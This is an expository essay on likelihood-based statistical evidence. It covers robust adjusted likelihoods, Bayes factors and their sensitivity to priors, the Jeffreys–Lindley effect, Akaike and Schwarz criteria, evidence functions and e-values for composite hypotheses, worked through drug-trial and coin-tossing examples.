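*Likelihood Inference in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* also surveys ways to correct the profile. One correction, due to David Cox and Nancy Reid, divides the profile by the square root of a measure of how much information the data contain about the nuisance parameters. In the Neyman–Scott problem, this multiplies the profile by one factor of σ for each pair, giving exactly the likelihood of the differences. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) abandons maximum likelihood for this problem and instead judges each possible variance σ² by whether S/σ² is a typical value of the chi-squared distribution it should follow.

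### When the model is wrong

Royall's limit also assumes that the model is correct. Royall and Tsou (2003), in *Interpreting statistical evidence by using imperfect models*, propose an adjustment for likelihoods and profiles when it isn't. Their robust adjusted likelihood raises the likelihood ratio to a power:

(L(θ₁)/L(θ₂))^(a/b).

Here a is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at its long-run peak, and b is the variance of its slope there, both per independent observation. If the model is correct, a and b are equal, so the ratio doesn't change. Otherwise, researchers estimate both from the data.

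Suppose a clerk enters each of the 17 patients in the drug trial twice, and an analyst treats the 34 records as 34 patients. The likelihood ratio for a success rate of 0.5 over one of 0.2 becomes 89², or about 7,900. Doubling every patient's contribution doubles the curvature but quadruples the variance of the slope, so a/b is 1/2, and the adjustment brings the ratio back to 89. The Poisson model for counts assumes that their variance equals their mean. If the variance is really three times the mean, a/b is 1/3, and the adjustment reduces a ratio of 512 to 8.

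Baskurt and Strug apply the method to genetic studies of large families, where the joint probability of the relatives' results is too hard to calculate. They multiply the probabilities for individual relatives as if the relatives were independent, and then adjust the ratio. They call the product a composite likelihood, a term unrelated to composite hypotheses. They prove that the adjusted ratio, including its profile version, has the same large-sample limit on misleading evidence, and they use it to look for genes associated with reading disability.

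The adjustment doesn't correct every wrong model. Raising a likelihood ratio to a positive power changes its strength but not which hypothesis it favours, so the adjustment can work only if the model's likelihood peaks at the right value in the long run. Royall and Tsou call the value where it peaks the object of inference, and require it to match the object of interest. Suppose an economist wants the mean income in a city but uses a symmetric model with double-exponential tails. The likelihood for the centre of that model peaks at the sample median. Since a few very high incomes pull the mean above the median, more data will favour the median over the mean without limit, with or without the adjustment. The analyst also has to know which observations are independent. Someone unaware of the duplicate records would estimate a/b as about 1 and keep the ratio of 7,900.

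### Law or convention?

Conditional and marginal likelihoods apply the law of likelihood to only part of the data, and the law doesn't specify which part. When no part captures all the relevant information, *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, III. Marginalization* (2023) describes a choice between the profile likelihood, which discards nothing, and a marginal likelihood, which is simpler but loses some information. In one of the paper's examples, the marginal likelihood still tends to peak closer to the truth and gives a narrower interval. Bickel (2015), in *Supplement to “Model fusion and multiple testing under the laws of likelihood”*, accepts that the choice of method may depend on criteria outside the statistical model.

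The profile is harder to classify. When there are few parameters and many observations, it often approximates a ratio to which the law applies. For the mean of a long series of normal readings, the profile ratio between two nearby means is close to the ratio we would get with the true variance. With five readings it is more of a convention, since the answer of 23 depends on giving each mean its own variance, and in the Neyman–Scott problem it is a bad convention.

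Likelihoodists usually choose between these methods by comparing how often each would produce misleading evidence. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, which Blume co-wrote, recommends a working likelihood that produces misleading evidence about as often as the true likelihood would. Royall and Tsou use the same standard for their adjustment. This is a sensible way to choose a method, and it doesn't contradict Royall's distinction between error rates and evidence, because one can use error rates to choose a method and still use the likelihood ratio to measure the evidence in each data set. But the law is no longer enough by itself. Given the same 20 pairs of readings, one likelihoodist could report a ratio of 48 in favor of half the true variance and another a ratio of 22 in favor of the true one, and they would need error rates, or some other principle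 outside the law, to settle which is right.

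## What happens if the likelihood is averaged over the hypothesis?

Instead of judging a composite hypothesis by its best-supported member, we can average the likelihood over all the members. Each member needs a weight, which represents how probable it is if the hypothesis is true. If hypothesis A gives the value θ the weight π_A(θ), and the weights total 1, the averaged likelihood is

m_A(x) = ∫ p_θ(x) π_A(θ) dθ.

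The Bayes factor for A over B is m_A(x)/m_B(x). Many statisticians call m_A(x) the marginal likelihood, but they also use that name for an unrelated method that keeps only part of the data.

The weights turn a composite hypothesis into a simple one. Suppose the hypothesis is "the success rate is somewhere between 0 and 1", with even weights. We could simulate it by picking a rate at random from that range and then treating 17 patients. Each number of successes from 0 to 17 then has probability 1/18. Because the hypothesis now gives each possible result a definite probability, the law of likelihood applies to it unchanged. The data also multiply the odds by the Bayes factor for anyone who holds these weights, as in the weighted-average formula for the urn.

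If the 52 kinds of trick deck have equal weights, the Bayes factor for "this is a trick deck" is 1, not the 52 that the general law gives.

### The drug trial with four sets of weights

For nine successes in 17 patients, the answer depends on what we take each hypothesis to mean:

| Weights within "above 0.2" | Weights within "at most 0.2" | Bayes factor for "above 0.2" |
|---|---|---|
| Even from 0.2 to 1 | Even from 0 to 0.2 | 274 |
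| Even from 0.2 to 1 | All on 0.2 | 33 |
| Even from 0.8 to 1 | All on 0.2 | 0.57 |
| All on 0.9 | All on 0.2 | 0.045 |

In the last row, the data favour "at most 0.2" by 22 to 1.

The generalised likelihood ratio, which uses only the best-fitting rate in each hypothesis, was 91. Averaging the likelihood evenly over rates from 0.2 to 1 includes rates that fit worse than 9/17, so the factor drops to 33. Averaging the other hypothesis's likelihood over rates from 0 to 0.2 as well reduces it proportionally more, because nine successes are very improbable if the rate is 0.1 or lower. The factor then rises to 274, three times the generalised ratio.

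Some choices of weights hardly matter. If the even weights above 0.2 stop at 0.5 or 0.8 instead of 1, the factor of 33 becomes 36 or 44. The third row is more troubling because its prior is reasonable. The researchers hoped for a success rate of 0.8 or more, and someone might have thought that the treatment would either achieve that or do nothing new. For that person, the trial is very slight evidence for a rate of 0.2. The calculation is correct, but it compares only those two possibilities, and the obvious reading of the data is that the true rate lies between them.

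### The Jeffreys–Lindley effect

The weights matter most when one hypothesis is an exact value and the other is everything else. Aitkin, Boys and Chadwick (2005) discuss a physicist who tests whether a rate is exactly 0.2. The observed rate is 0.201652 with a standard error of 0.00055, which implies about half a million observations. The two-sided p-value is 0.0028, and the best-fitting rate has a likelihood 87 times that of 0.2. But when the physicist spreads the alternative's weight evenly from 0 to 1, the Bayes factor favours exactly 0.2 by about 8 to 1.

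This happens because the data fit only rates within about a thousandth of 0.2017. Spreading the weight evenly from 0 to 1 puts roughly 0.2% of it there and nearly all the rest on rates, such as 0.5, that the data rule out. If the weight is spread only from 0.15 to 0.25, the averaged likelihood is ten times as high, and the data favour the alternative by a factor of 1.2. If it is spread from 0.19 to 0.21, the factor is 6.

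When the parameter has no upper limit, wide enough weights make any fixed data favour the exact value. Suppose n normal measurements with a standard deviation of 1 have an average z standard errors from zero. Let the weights for a non-zero mean follow a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The Bayes factor for a mean of exactly zero is

√(1 + nτ²) × exp(−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)).

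As τ grows, the exponential levels off at exp(−z²/2) while the square root keeps growing. With 50 measurements and z = 2, a result that is just significant at the 5% level, the factors are:

| τ | Bayes factor for a mean of exactly zero |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 96 |

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, proves that such a switch exists for any result more than one standard error from zero. Here it occurs at τ = 0.99. Lovric concludes that two analysts with sensible priors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. That overstates the difference in this example, because 0.83 and 1.47 both mean that the data provide almost no evidence. The disagreement is more serious in Lovric's larger example, where 5,000 measurements with z = 1.96 give a factor for zero of 0.62 if τ is 0.05 and 20.7 if τ is 2.

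No choice of τ produces strong evidence against zero in the smaller study. At z = 2, the averaged likelihood is at most about 2.2 times the likelihood at zero, while the generalised likelihood ratio is 7.4.

Harold Jeffreys described the effect in 1939, and Dennis Lindley called it a paradox in 1957. Lindley held z fixed and let the sample grow, so the p-value stayed the same while the Bayes factor increasingly favoured the exact value. According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013), Maurice Bartlett quickly pointed out that Lindley had left out the width of the weights, which makes the result "much more arbitrary".

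Collecting more data solves part of the problem. If the true mean isn't zero, z grows with the sample size, and the Bayes factor eventually favours "not zero" for any fixed τ. But in a large sample, doubling τ still doubles the Bayes factor in favour of zero. As Cousins remarks, this can surprise people who know Bayesian methods from parameter estimation, where the prior's influence usually fades as data accumulate.

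The calculation behind this result is correct. Someone who spreads the weights for "not zero" over a very wide range has predicted a large effect, and a small one should count against that prediction. The mistake is choosing wide weights to seem neutral.

Averaging also has an advantage over the general law, under which an exact hypothesis can at best tie with its denial. If a million tosses give exactly 500,000 heads, the Bayes factor favours "the coin is fair" by about 800 to 1 when the weights for a biased coin are spread evenly over chances of heads from 0 to 1, and by 16 to 1 when they are spread evenly from 0.49 to 0.51. Most people would say that such a result supports fairness, and averaging allows for this, although the strength of the support depends on the weights.

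### Who chooses the weights?

Likelihoodists object that the weights don't come from the data. If an urn comes from a stockroom whose contents we know, the weights are facts about the stockroom, and nobody objects to averaging. But a new drug doesn't come from a stockroom of drugs with known success rates, so two people who read the same trial report can compute factors of 274 and 33 solely because they chose different weights.

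Bayesians answer that a vague hypothesis makes no prediction until someone supplies the weights. "The rate is above 0.2" doesn't specify how probable nine successes are, so there is no prediction to compare with the result. On this view, a likelihoodist who refuses to choose weights in order to avoid a subjective choice has only left the hypothesis unfinished. This is a good answer about the strength of the evidence but a less convincing one about its direction, because the direction is sometimes the same for all weights, and in the drug trial it is the same for nearly all reasonable ones.

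Objective Bayesians try to remove the disagreement by choosing the weights with a formal rule. Two analysts who follow the same rule get the same number, which Chugg and colleagues count in its favour. *JASP*, a widely used statistics program, has such a rule for comparing means. Its default is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, with a scale of about 0.707. For the example with 50 measurements and z = 2, Lovric finds that this scale gives a factor of almost exactly 1. A scale of 0.6 gives 0.9 in favour of zero, and a scale of 1 gives 1.3. The statistician Christian Robert complained in 2016 that the scale "has no particular reason to be set to 1", and the same could be said of 0.707. Agreement on a rule doesn't show that its weights describe the hypothesis anyone wanted to test.

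Rules for choosing the weights also work poorly when the weights are meant to express complete ignorance. Equal weights over an infinite range can't add up to 1, so their overall level is arbitrary, and so is a Bayes factor that uses them for only one of the hypotheses. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) connects this problem with the Jeffreys–Lindley effect and mentions that both can be avoided by replacing the exact value with an interval, so that one prior distribution can cover both hypotheses. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) instead finds that choosing the weights by an objective rule can remove the dependence on sample size, but describes this as only a partial remedy.

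Another response is to report how much the choice of prior matters. Kass and Raftery (1995), in a standard review of Bayes factors, say it is important and feasible to check how sensitive the conclusions are to the priors. Robust Bayesians specify a whole class of plausible priors and report the range of Bayes factors it produces, an approach that *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) tries to make computationally practical for complex models. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) recommends reporting the Bayes factor as a function of the prior, with the priors arranged by how far they depart from the null hypothesis. A likelihoodist should find this familiar, because if each prior put all its weight on one parameter value, the graph would be the likelihood function, up to a constant.

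### "Newton's theory is false"

Some hypotheses have no parameter to average over. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes this point about hypotheses that merely deny another, such as "Newton's theory is false". Einstein's theory predicts that the sun bends starlight about twice as much as a Newtonian calculation does, so an observation of the bending can favour one of these theories over the other. But the hypothesis that Newton's theory is false includes Einstein's theory, every other proposed rival and all those that nobody has thought of. To average the likelihood over them, we would need a weight for each theory and the probability of the observation under each.

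Sober advises comparing Newton's theory with specific rivals, such as Einstein's. That comparison can show that the data favor Einstein's theory over Newton's, but not that Newton's is probably false. A Bayesian who wants that probability has to include an estimate for the unknown theories, which may be little more than a guess. The general law doesn't help either, because someone can always invent a theory that predicts exactly what happened. If such inventions count, the best-supported member of "Newton's theory is false" will fit any observation perfectly.

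### Averaging out nuisance parameters

Averaging can also remove a nuisance parameter, producing an integrated likelihood. Berger, Liseo and Wolpert (1999), in *Integrated likelihood methods for eliminating nuisance parameters*, observe that statisticians tend to treat it as a by-product of Bayesian analysis, and argue that it deserves study in its own right, especially with default weights. In a blog post, the economist Giles (2012) describes the method as Bayesian in its computations but not in its philosophy. One can average over the nuisance parameter without giving the parameter of interest a prior.

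In the Neyman–Scott problem, averaging avoids the error of the profile likelihood, which peaks near half the true variance. Suppose we average over each blood sample's true value with even weights. For each pair of readings, the likelihood as a function of the true value is a bell curve whose width is proportional to σ, so averaging multiplies the pair's peak likelihood by σ. The result is exactly the likelihood of the differences within pairs, which peaks close to the true variance. The even weights have an infinite total, but this doesn't affect comparisons between values of σ, because the same arbitrary constant applies to every value and cancels.

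Averaging also protects against being misled by a sharp ridge in the likelihood. Giles reports that Berger and colleagues discuss this case. Suppose that under hypothesis A the likelihood is 10 for 1% of the nuisance values and 1 for the rest, while under B it is 5 for all of them. The profile likelihood favours A by 2 to 1 because it uses only the highest likelihood under each hypothesis. With equal weights, the average likelihood is 1.09 under A and 5 under B, so the data favour B by 4.6 to 1.

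The choice of weights still affects the answer when data are scarce. For the readings 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, the profile likelihood favours a mean of 6 over a mean of 5 by a factor of 23. Averaging over the unknown standard deviation σ with weights proportional to 1/σ, a common default, also gives 23, while equal weights on σ give 12. This disagreement is much smaller than wide weights can cause in the Jeffreys–Lindley effect, because both means share the same weights for σ. The case for averaging is therefore stronger for nuisance parameters than for the parameter under test.

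### Evidence for graduates but against adults

The urn example showed that Bayes factors can violate coherence by giving a hypothesis less support than another that entails it. Lavine and Schervish showed in *Bayes Factors* that if we read Bayes factors as measures of support, they share this flaw with p-values.

An example from Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023), in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, makes the result less mysterious. Someone picks a person at random from a country's population, and we learn that this person favours vaccination against COVID-19. Suppose the figures are as follows:

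| Group | Share of population | Share of the group in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates over 20 | 20% | 90% |
| Other people over 20 | 60% | 45% |
| People aged 20 or under | 20% | 75% |

In all, 60% of the population is in favour. Of the supporters, 30% are graduates over 20 and 75% are over 20. The news therefore raises the probability that the person is a graduate over 20 from 20% to 30%, a Bayes factor of 1.7. It lowers the probability that the person is over 20 from 80% to 75%, a Bayes factor of 0.75. So it is evidence for "a graduate over 20" and evidence against "over 20", although the first entails the second.

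Al-Labadi and colleagues see no real incoherence here, because evidence concerns how beliefs change, not how strong they are. The person is still far more likely to be over 20 than to be a graduate over 20. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) quotes Lavine and Schervish as taking the same view of the Bayes factor, and adds that Lindley preferred to report the posterior odds instead.

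This defence is convincing for anyone who wants to know what the data contributed. It also means a large Bayes factor is not enough to accept a hypothesis. Al-Labadi and colleagues accept this and judge the strength of the evidence by how probable the hypothesis is after seeing the data. With even weights from 0 to 1, the drug trial raises the probability of "above 0.2" from 80% to 99.9%. They would call the evidence strong because of that final probability rather than the Bayes factor of 274.

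Posterior probabilities are coherent as long as they come from a single prior, but common software defaults can break this condition. Mulder (2026), in *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses*, gives an example from a psychology experiment with two effects. One analyst compares "both effects are positive and the first is larger" with "both are zero" and "anything else". Another compares "both are zero" with "not both zero". Each gives equal prior probabilities to the hypotheses they compare. From the same data, the first analyst gets a probability of 12% that both effects are positive and the first is larger, while the second gets only 3% for "not both zero", which includes that case.

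Mulder's solution is to derive all the starting probabilities from one prior distribution over the effects. The first analyst's hypotheses then start at 2.6%, 25% and 72.4% instead of a third each, and the results no longer depend on how an analyst divides up the possibilities. The Bayes factors don't change, and they can still favour a narrow hypothesis over a broader one. The Bayes factor for an ordering against the unrestricted hypothesis is the ordering's share of the probability after the data divided by its share before. The ordering here starts with about 10% of the unrestricted prior, so its factor can't exceed about 10.

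### Combining two hospitals

Bayes factors from separate studies multiply correctly if we update the weights with each study's data before calculating the next factor. Suppose again that the drug trial took place in two hospitals that share one success rate, with seven successes in eight patients at the first and two in nine at the second. We compare "above 0.2", with even weights, to exactly 0.2. The first hospital's data give a factor of about 1,695 for "above 0.2". If we use even weights again for the second hospital, its data give 0.28, and the product of the two factors is 476. The factor calculated from all 17 patients together is 33.

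The product is too high because it uses the even weights twice. After seven successes in eight patients, most of the weight within "above 0.2" should have moved to high success rates, which make two successes in nine very improbable. With the updated weights, the second hospital's data favour 0.2 by 51 to 1, so the combined factor is 1,695/51, or 33. Starting with the second hospital gives the same answer. *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part III* illustrates this with graphs in which the logarithms of the factors for successive batches add up to the logarithm for the complete data. *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* argues that this agreement is possible only because Bayes factors are sensitive to the prior, and that methods designed to be insensitive to the prior lose it.

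Chugg and colleagues judge that subjective Bayes factors fully meet two criteria, combining evidence and matching the analysis of the pooled data. They judge that objective Bayes factors meet the first only partly and the second not at all. An objective rule can produce different weights for a pooled study than for its parts, for example when the weights in a regression depend on the values of the explanatory variables.

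A reader who finds the factors 1,695 and 0.28 in two published articles can't calculate the 33 from them. As with the generalised likelihood ratio, the articles also have to provide the data or the likelihood functions so that readers can apply their own weights.

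## Should a more flexible hypothesis be penalised?

Averaging penalises flexible hypotheses automatically, but the general law doesn't. If one model contains another, the larger model's best-fitting member fits at least as well as the smaller model's, so under the general law the evidence can never favour the smaller one.

Suppose the 17 patients in the drug trial came from two hospitals, with five successes in eight patients at the first and four in nine at the second. One model gives both hospitals the same success rate, and a larger model allows two different rates. The best single rate is 9/17, and the best pair is 5/8 and 4/9. The pair makes the data 1.32 times as probable as the single rate does. No result could have favoured the single rate, so the ratio reflects both the evidence about the hospitals and the effect of having an extra number to adjust.

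### Asking which model predicts better

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober addressed this problem in "Why Likelihood?", a chapter of the 2004 volume *The Nature of Scientific Evidence*. They argued that both parts of the law of likelihood are correct when the rivals have the same number of adjustable parameters, but not otherwise. To compare models of different sizes, they asked which one would predict new data better. Their answer uses a criterion that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike developed in the early 1970s:

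AIC = −2 ln L̂ + 2r,

where L̂ is the highest likelihood in the model and r is the number of parameters fitted to the data. Lower values are better.

The penalty corrects for judging a model on the same data used to fit it. In large samples, the best-fitting value of a parameter has a higher log-likelihood than the true value on those data, by half a unit on average, but a lower one on a new data set of the same size, also by half a unit on average. The maximised log-likelihood therefore overstates how well the fitted model will predict new data by about one unit per parameter. Correcting this for r parameters means subtracting r from the log-likelihood, which becomes adding 2r when the log-likelihood is multiplied by −2.

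Akaike measured a model's distance from the truth by its Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability, averaged over data from the true process. As Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019) explain in *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, Akaike's criterion estimates the fitted model's average distance from the truth, apart from a constant that is the same for every model.

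For the two hospitals, the criterion gives:

| Successes at the two hospitals | AIC with one rate | AIC with two rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 and 4 of 9 | 25.5 | 27.0 |
| 7 of 8 and 2 of 9 | 25.5 | 19.6 |

In the first row, adding a second rate improves the fit by less than the penalty, so the criterion favours a single rate. In the second row, the hospitals differ enough that the criterion favours two rates.

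Nobody believes that two hospitals have exactly the same success rate. But with so few patients, estimating the rates separately adds a lot of noise. By the approximation behind the criterion, a single rate predicts better on average unless the true rates differ by more than about 24 percentage points. So someone who wants accurate predictions can sensibly prefer a model they know to be false. *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* (Sober 2002) discusses the same kind of comparison, between a model in which two populations have equal means and one in which the means differ.

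So AIC does not measure support for "the hospitals have the same rate". The larger model is true whenever the smaller one is, even when the smaller one has the lower AIC. Forster and Sober replaced the question about support with one about prediction, which is often more useful but leaves the original question unanswered.

The penalty also doesn't help answer whether the drug beats the old treatment. The hypotheses "above 0.2" and "at most 0.2" have one adjustable parameter each, so the penalties cancel and leave the ratio of 91 unchanged. When both hypotheses are simple, neither has a penalty, and the difference in AIC is −2 times the log-likelihood ratio.

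The criterion also depends on researchers counting every parameter they fit to the data. A model that gives each of the 17 patients a separate success rate fits the results perfectly, but its 17 parameters give it an AIC of 34, compared with 23.6 for a fixed rate of 0.5. The approximation is unreliable with as many parameters as patients, but the penalty correctly counts against the more flexible model. However, someone who writes down the observed sequence after the trial and calls it a simple hypothesis counts no parameters and gets an AIC of 0. The penalty therefore protects against flexible models only if researchers specify the models before they see the data.

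### Error rates as samples grow

Dennis and colleagues object for a different reason to using Akaike's criterion as a measure of evidence. They argue that more data should make every kind of error rarer, and that Akaike's criterion fails this requirement.

Suppose that the smaller of two models is true and the larger has one surplus parameter. In large samples, twice the logarithm of the maximised likelihood ratio then behaves like the square of a standard normal variable, whatever the sample size. Akaike's criterion prefers the larger model when this quantity exceeds 2, which happens about 16% of the time. Gideon Schwarz's criterion, also known as BIC, replaces the penalty of 2r with r ln n, where n is the number of observations. Its threshold rises as data accumulate:

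| Observations | Akaike prefers the larger model | Schwarz prefers the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 0.24% |
| 1,000,000 | 16% | 0.02% |

If the larger model is true and the smaller one is not, both criteria become almost certain to choose it in the end.

A related weakness is that Akaike's criterion can never favour a model with one fewer parameter by more than 2, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e, or about 2.7. If a million tosses give exactly 500,000 heads, Akaike's criterion favours "the coin is fair" by only 2. Schwarz's criterion favours it by 13.8, a likelihood ratio of 1,000. This is close to the Bayes factor of 800 for even weights, as expected, because Schwarz derived his criterion from a Bayesian argument.

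The heavier penalty misses more small effects. Suppose that a true effect is three standard errors from zero in a study with a million observations. Schwarz's criterion leaves it out about 76% of the time and Akaike's about 6% of the time. Dennis and colleagues recommend criteria like Schwarz's to researchers who want to identify the process behind the data, but grant that Akaike's suits statistical prediction. A surplus parameter usually harms predictions less than a missing one, so the constant 16% error rate of Akaike's criterion need not worry Forster and Sober. That error rate is a serious objection only if one reads the criterion as measuring evidence about which model is true.

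### Evidence functions

Dennis and colleagues base their requirement on Lele's concept of an evidence function, a statistic that estimates how much farther one model is than another from the process that generated the data. If the chosen measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the models are simple, this statistic is the log-likelihood ratio divided by the number of observations.

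The approach keeps Royall's fixed benchmarks, under which evidence is strong for one model, strong for the other, or weak. As the sample grows, the probabilities of weak evidence and of misleading evidence must both go to zero. This must hold even if both models are wrong, in which case "misleading" means favouring the model farther from the truth. The only exception is when both models are equally far from the truth.

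For example, Dennis and colleagues take a coin whose true chance of heads is 0.65 and compare the hypotheses that the chance is 0.75 and that it is 0.5. The value 0.75 is slightly closer to the truth by the Kullback–Leibler measure, so strong evidence for 0.5 would be misleading. The probability of a likelihood ratio of 8 or more in favour of 0.5 rises to roughly 20% after about 100 tosses, then falls to about 9% after 1,000 and 0.2% after 5,000. It can rise well above the 1/k bound of 12.5% because that bound applies only when one of the two hypotheses is true.

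A Neyman–Pearson test of 0.75 against 0.5 at the 5% level instead gets worse with more tosses, rejecting 0.75 about 70% of the time with 100 tosses and almost always with 1,000. Dennis and colleagues think this "should give pause to all science", which seems too strong. The test is right to reject 0.75, because that hypothesis is false, and the mistake is to conclude that 0.5 must be better. They concede that a one-sided test of "at least 0.75" would avoid the problem here.

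One proposal for composite hypotheses is to use the difference between two models' values on a criterion such as Schwarz's. As the sample size n grows, the errors vanish if the penalty per parameter grows more slowly than n but faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Akaike's criterion has a constant penalty. Its errors still vanish when the best members of the two models are at different distances from the truth, but not when the models overlap and share the same best member. The second case is common in regression, where researchers often compare models that differ only in a few surplus variables. *Evidential Analysis* extends the approach to regression, analysis of variance and the other standard linear models.

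*Entropy, Statistical Evidence, and Scientific Inference* compares the likelihood principle to the ideal gas law, a useful limiting case that real situations only approximate. The principle assumes that the model is known exactly, but scientists nearly always have to guess it. It is then more sensible to ask which model is closer to the truth than which is true.

But this, too, changes the question. If one of the models is true, the evidence function eventually identifies it, so the result bears on the original hypotheses. If neither is true, strong evidence for "the hospitals have the same rate" means only that allowing two rates wouldn't bring the model closer to the truth.

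The conditions also do little to determine how strong the evidence is. Lele proved that, among evidence functions, the likelihood ratio has the highest probability of producing strong evidence in large samples, though others are less sensitive to outliers. There is no similar result for choosing a penalty. Doubling Schwarz's penalty would satisfy the same conditions, but the ratio in favour of the fair coin would rise from 1,000 to a million.

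### Does a ratio mean the same thing everywhere?

Vieland thinks the difficulty arises even without added parameters. She argues that restricting the law to simple hypotheses hid a calibration problem, because nobody had shown that equal likelihood ratios represent equal amounts of evidence in different problems.

Royall thought that a given likelihood ratio means the same strength of evidence in every context. In a passage that *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* quotes, he argues from the ratio's effect on the odds, which is the same in genetics as in coin tossing. He also had the white-ball scale, which expresses a ratio as a number of white balls drawn in a row from an urn. Vieland refers to Forster and Sober for her objections to his arguments.

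The comparison with white balls seems circular. Translating a ratio from a drug trial into white balls preserves the strength of the evidence only if equal ratios mean equal strength, which is what the comparison is supposed to show. The argument from the odds avoids this circularity, but only for people willing to assign odds.

Vieland compares the likelihood ratio to the volume of mercury in a thermometer. The volume is easy to read, but temperature also depends on pressure. With two simple hypotheses, the ratio is a single number, and we can easily take it for the evidence itself. When the hypotheses are "the coin is biased towards tails" and "the coin is fair", the ratio is a curve with one value for each possible bias, and we have to ask which features of the curve correspond to the evidence.

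The usual choice is the highest likelihood the hypothesis allows. Vieland objects that the resulting ratio can never favour the fair coin, and that it can fall when new data also favour a bias. If ten tosses give no heads, the maximum ratio for a bias is 1,024. Three heads in the next ten favour a bias by 2.3 on their own, but the maximum for all 20 tosses is only 223. She thinks evidence doesn't behave like this, since a blood-type match doesn't weaken the case against a suspect whose DNA already matched. Her comparison is not quite fair, because both matches point to the same suspect, while the two sets of tosses point to different biases.

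Her method is to write down how evidence ought to behave and then look for a formula that behaves that way. With the same share of heads, more tosses should strengthen the evidence, whether it favours bias or fairness, but each additional toss should add less. With a fixed number of tosses, the evidence for bias should weaken as the share of heads rises towards one half, until it becomes evidence for fairness. Neither the maximum of the curve nor the area under it meets all these requirements. The maximum divided by the area does:

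| Result | Maximum ratio for bias over fairness | Maximum divided by area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 heads in 10 | 1,024 | 11.0 |
| 1 head in 20 | 19,800 | 7.9 |
| 20 heads in 100 | 235 million | 10.0 |
| 50 heads in 100 | 1 | 16.1 |

The last row improves on the maximum ratio, because its result now counts as fairly strong evidence that the coin is fair. The other rows are hard to accept, because by this measure 20 heads in 100 tosses are weaker evidence of bias than no heads in ten. A fair coin gives no heads in ten tosses about one time in 1,000, but it gives 20 or fewer heads in 100 tosses less than one time in a billion.

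The reason is that the maximum and the area are both relative to the likelihood of a fair coin, which cancels when we divide the maximum by the area, so the result measures only how sharply the curve peaks. The measure also has the fault that Vieland found in the maximum. If the first ten tosses give no heads and the next ten give one, the second ten clearly favour a bias, but the measure falls from 11.0 to 7.9. The area also depends on how we express the parameter, as even weights do.

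Vieland presents the formula only as a first step, like the early thermoscopes, which showed changes in temperature before anyone had defined a degree. Unlike Forster and Sober, she keeps the original question of how strongly the data support a biased coin over a fair one. Her formula doesn't answer that question, because it loses information about how well the fair coin explains the data.

Her doubt about calibration is more persuasive for maximised ratios, which have no fixed effect on the odds. Likelihoodists often read them on the same scale as simple ratios anyway. Cahusac (2024), in *Likelihood Ratio Test and the Evidential Approach for 2 × 2 Tables*, recommends his verbal scale even for ratios that use the best-fitting rates. In one of his invented trials, 80 of 10,000 treated patients die, compared with 120 of 10,000 on placebo. The log-likelihood ratio for different death rates over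 equal ones is 4.07, or "extremely strong" evidence on his scale. Subtracting one unit for the extra parameter, as Akaike's criterion does, would reduce it to 3.07, or "strong". Subtracting half of ln 20,000, as Schwarz's criterion does, would reduce it to −0.9, which slightly favours equal rates.

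## Can e-values carry the likelihood ratio over to composite hypotheses?

The 1/k bound on misleading evidence does not hold under the general law, and the penalties for flexible models were not designed to restore it. Since about 2020, a growing number of statisticians have instead made the bound the defining requirement and looked for measures of evidence that satisfy it, whether the hypotheses are simple or composite.

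### A bet against every member of the null

An e-value is the observed value of a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. If E(x) is its value when the data are x, the requirement is

∑ p(x)E(x) ≤ 1 for every distribution p in the null hypothesis.

In betting terms, a ticket costs one dollar and pays E(x) dollars, so an e-value of 33 means that the bet turned one dollar into 33. If the null hypothesis is "the success rate is at most 0.2", the buyer must have no expected profit at any rate up to 0.2. The 1/k bound then holds at every one of those rates, by the same argument as for the likelihood ratio.

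We already know that a likelihood ratio against a simple null hypothesis p qualifies, whatever rival distribution q we choose in advance:

∑ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = ∑ q(x) = 1.

The generalised likelihood ratio doesn't, because its numerator is not a distribution. Suppose the null hypothesis is a single success rate θ and the rival is whichever rate fits the 17 patients best. The formula for θ cancels as before, leaving

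∑ C(17, x) (x/17)ˣ (1 − x/17)¹⁷⁻ˣ, for x from 0 to 17,

where C(17, x) is the number of orders in which x successes can fall among 17 patients. The sum is about 5.86 for any θ strictly between 0 and 1. Each outcome gets its probability from a different rate, the one that suits it best, so the probabilities add up to 586%. A ticket that paid the generalised ratio would return $5.86 on average when the null hypothesis was true.

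In a single trial this does little harm. As the section on counterexamples showed, when the true rate is 0.5, the best-fitting rate has at least 8 times the likelihood of the true rate in less than 5% of trials. Multiplying the ratios from several trials does much more harm. When the null hypothesis is true, the product of ten such ratios from independent trials averages almost 50 million, while the product of ten independent e-values averages at most 1.

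### Universal inference

The simplest general recipe for a composite null hypothesis is universal inference, which Larry Wasserman and colleagues introduced in 2020. It has three steps:

1. Choose a distribution q to represent the alternative without looking at the data it will have to predict. It can be a single success rate, an average over many rates, or a series of predictions in which each patient's result is predicted from the earlier patients.
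2. After the trial, find the member of the null hypothesis that fits the data best.
3. Divide the probability that q gave the data by the probability under that best-fitting member.

The denominator therefore uses whichever member of the null hypothesis turns out to fit the data best, while the numerator uses a distribution q chosen before the trial. No member of the null gives the data a higher probability than the best-fitting one, so the ratio is never larger than q(x)/p(x) for any p in the null. Since q(x)/p(x) averages 1 if p is true, the ratio is an e-value.

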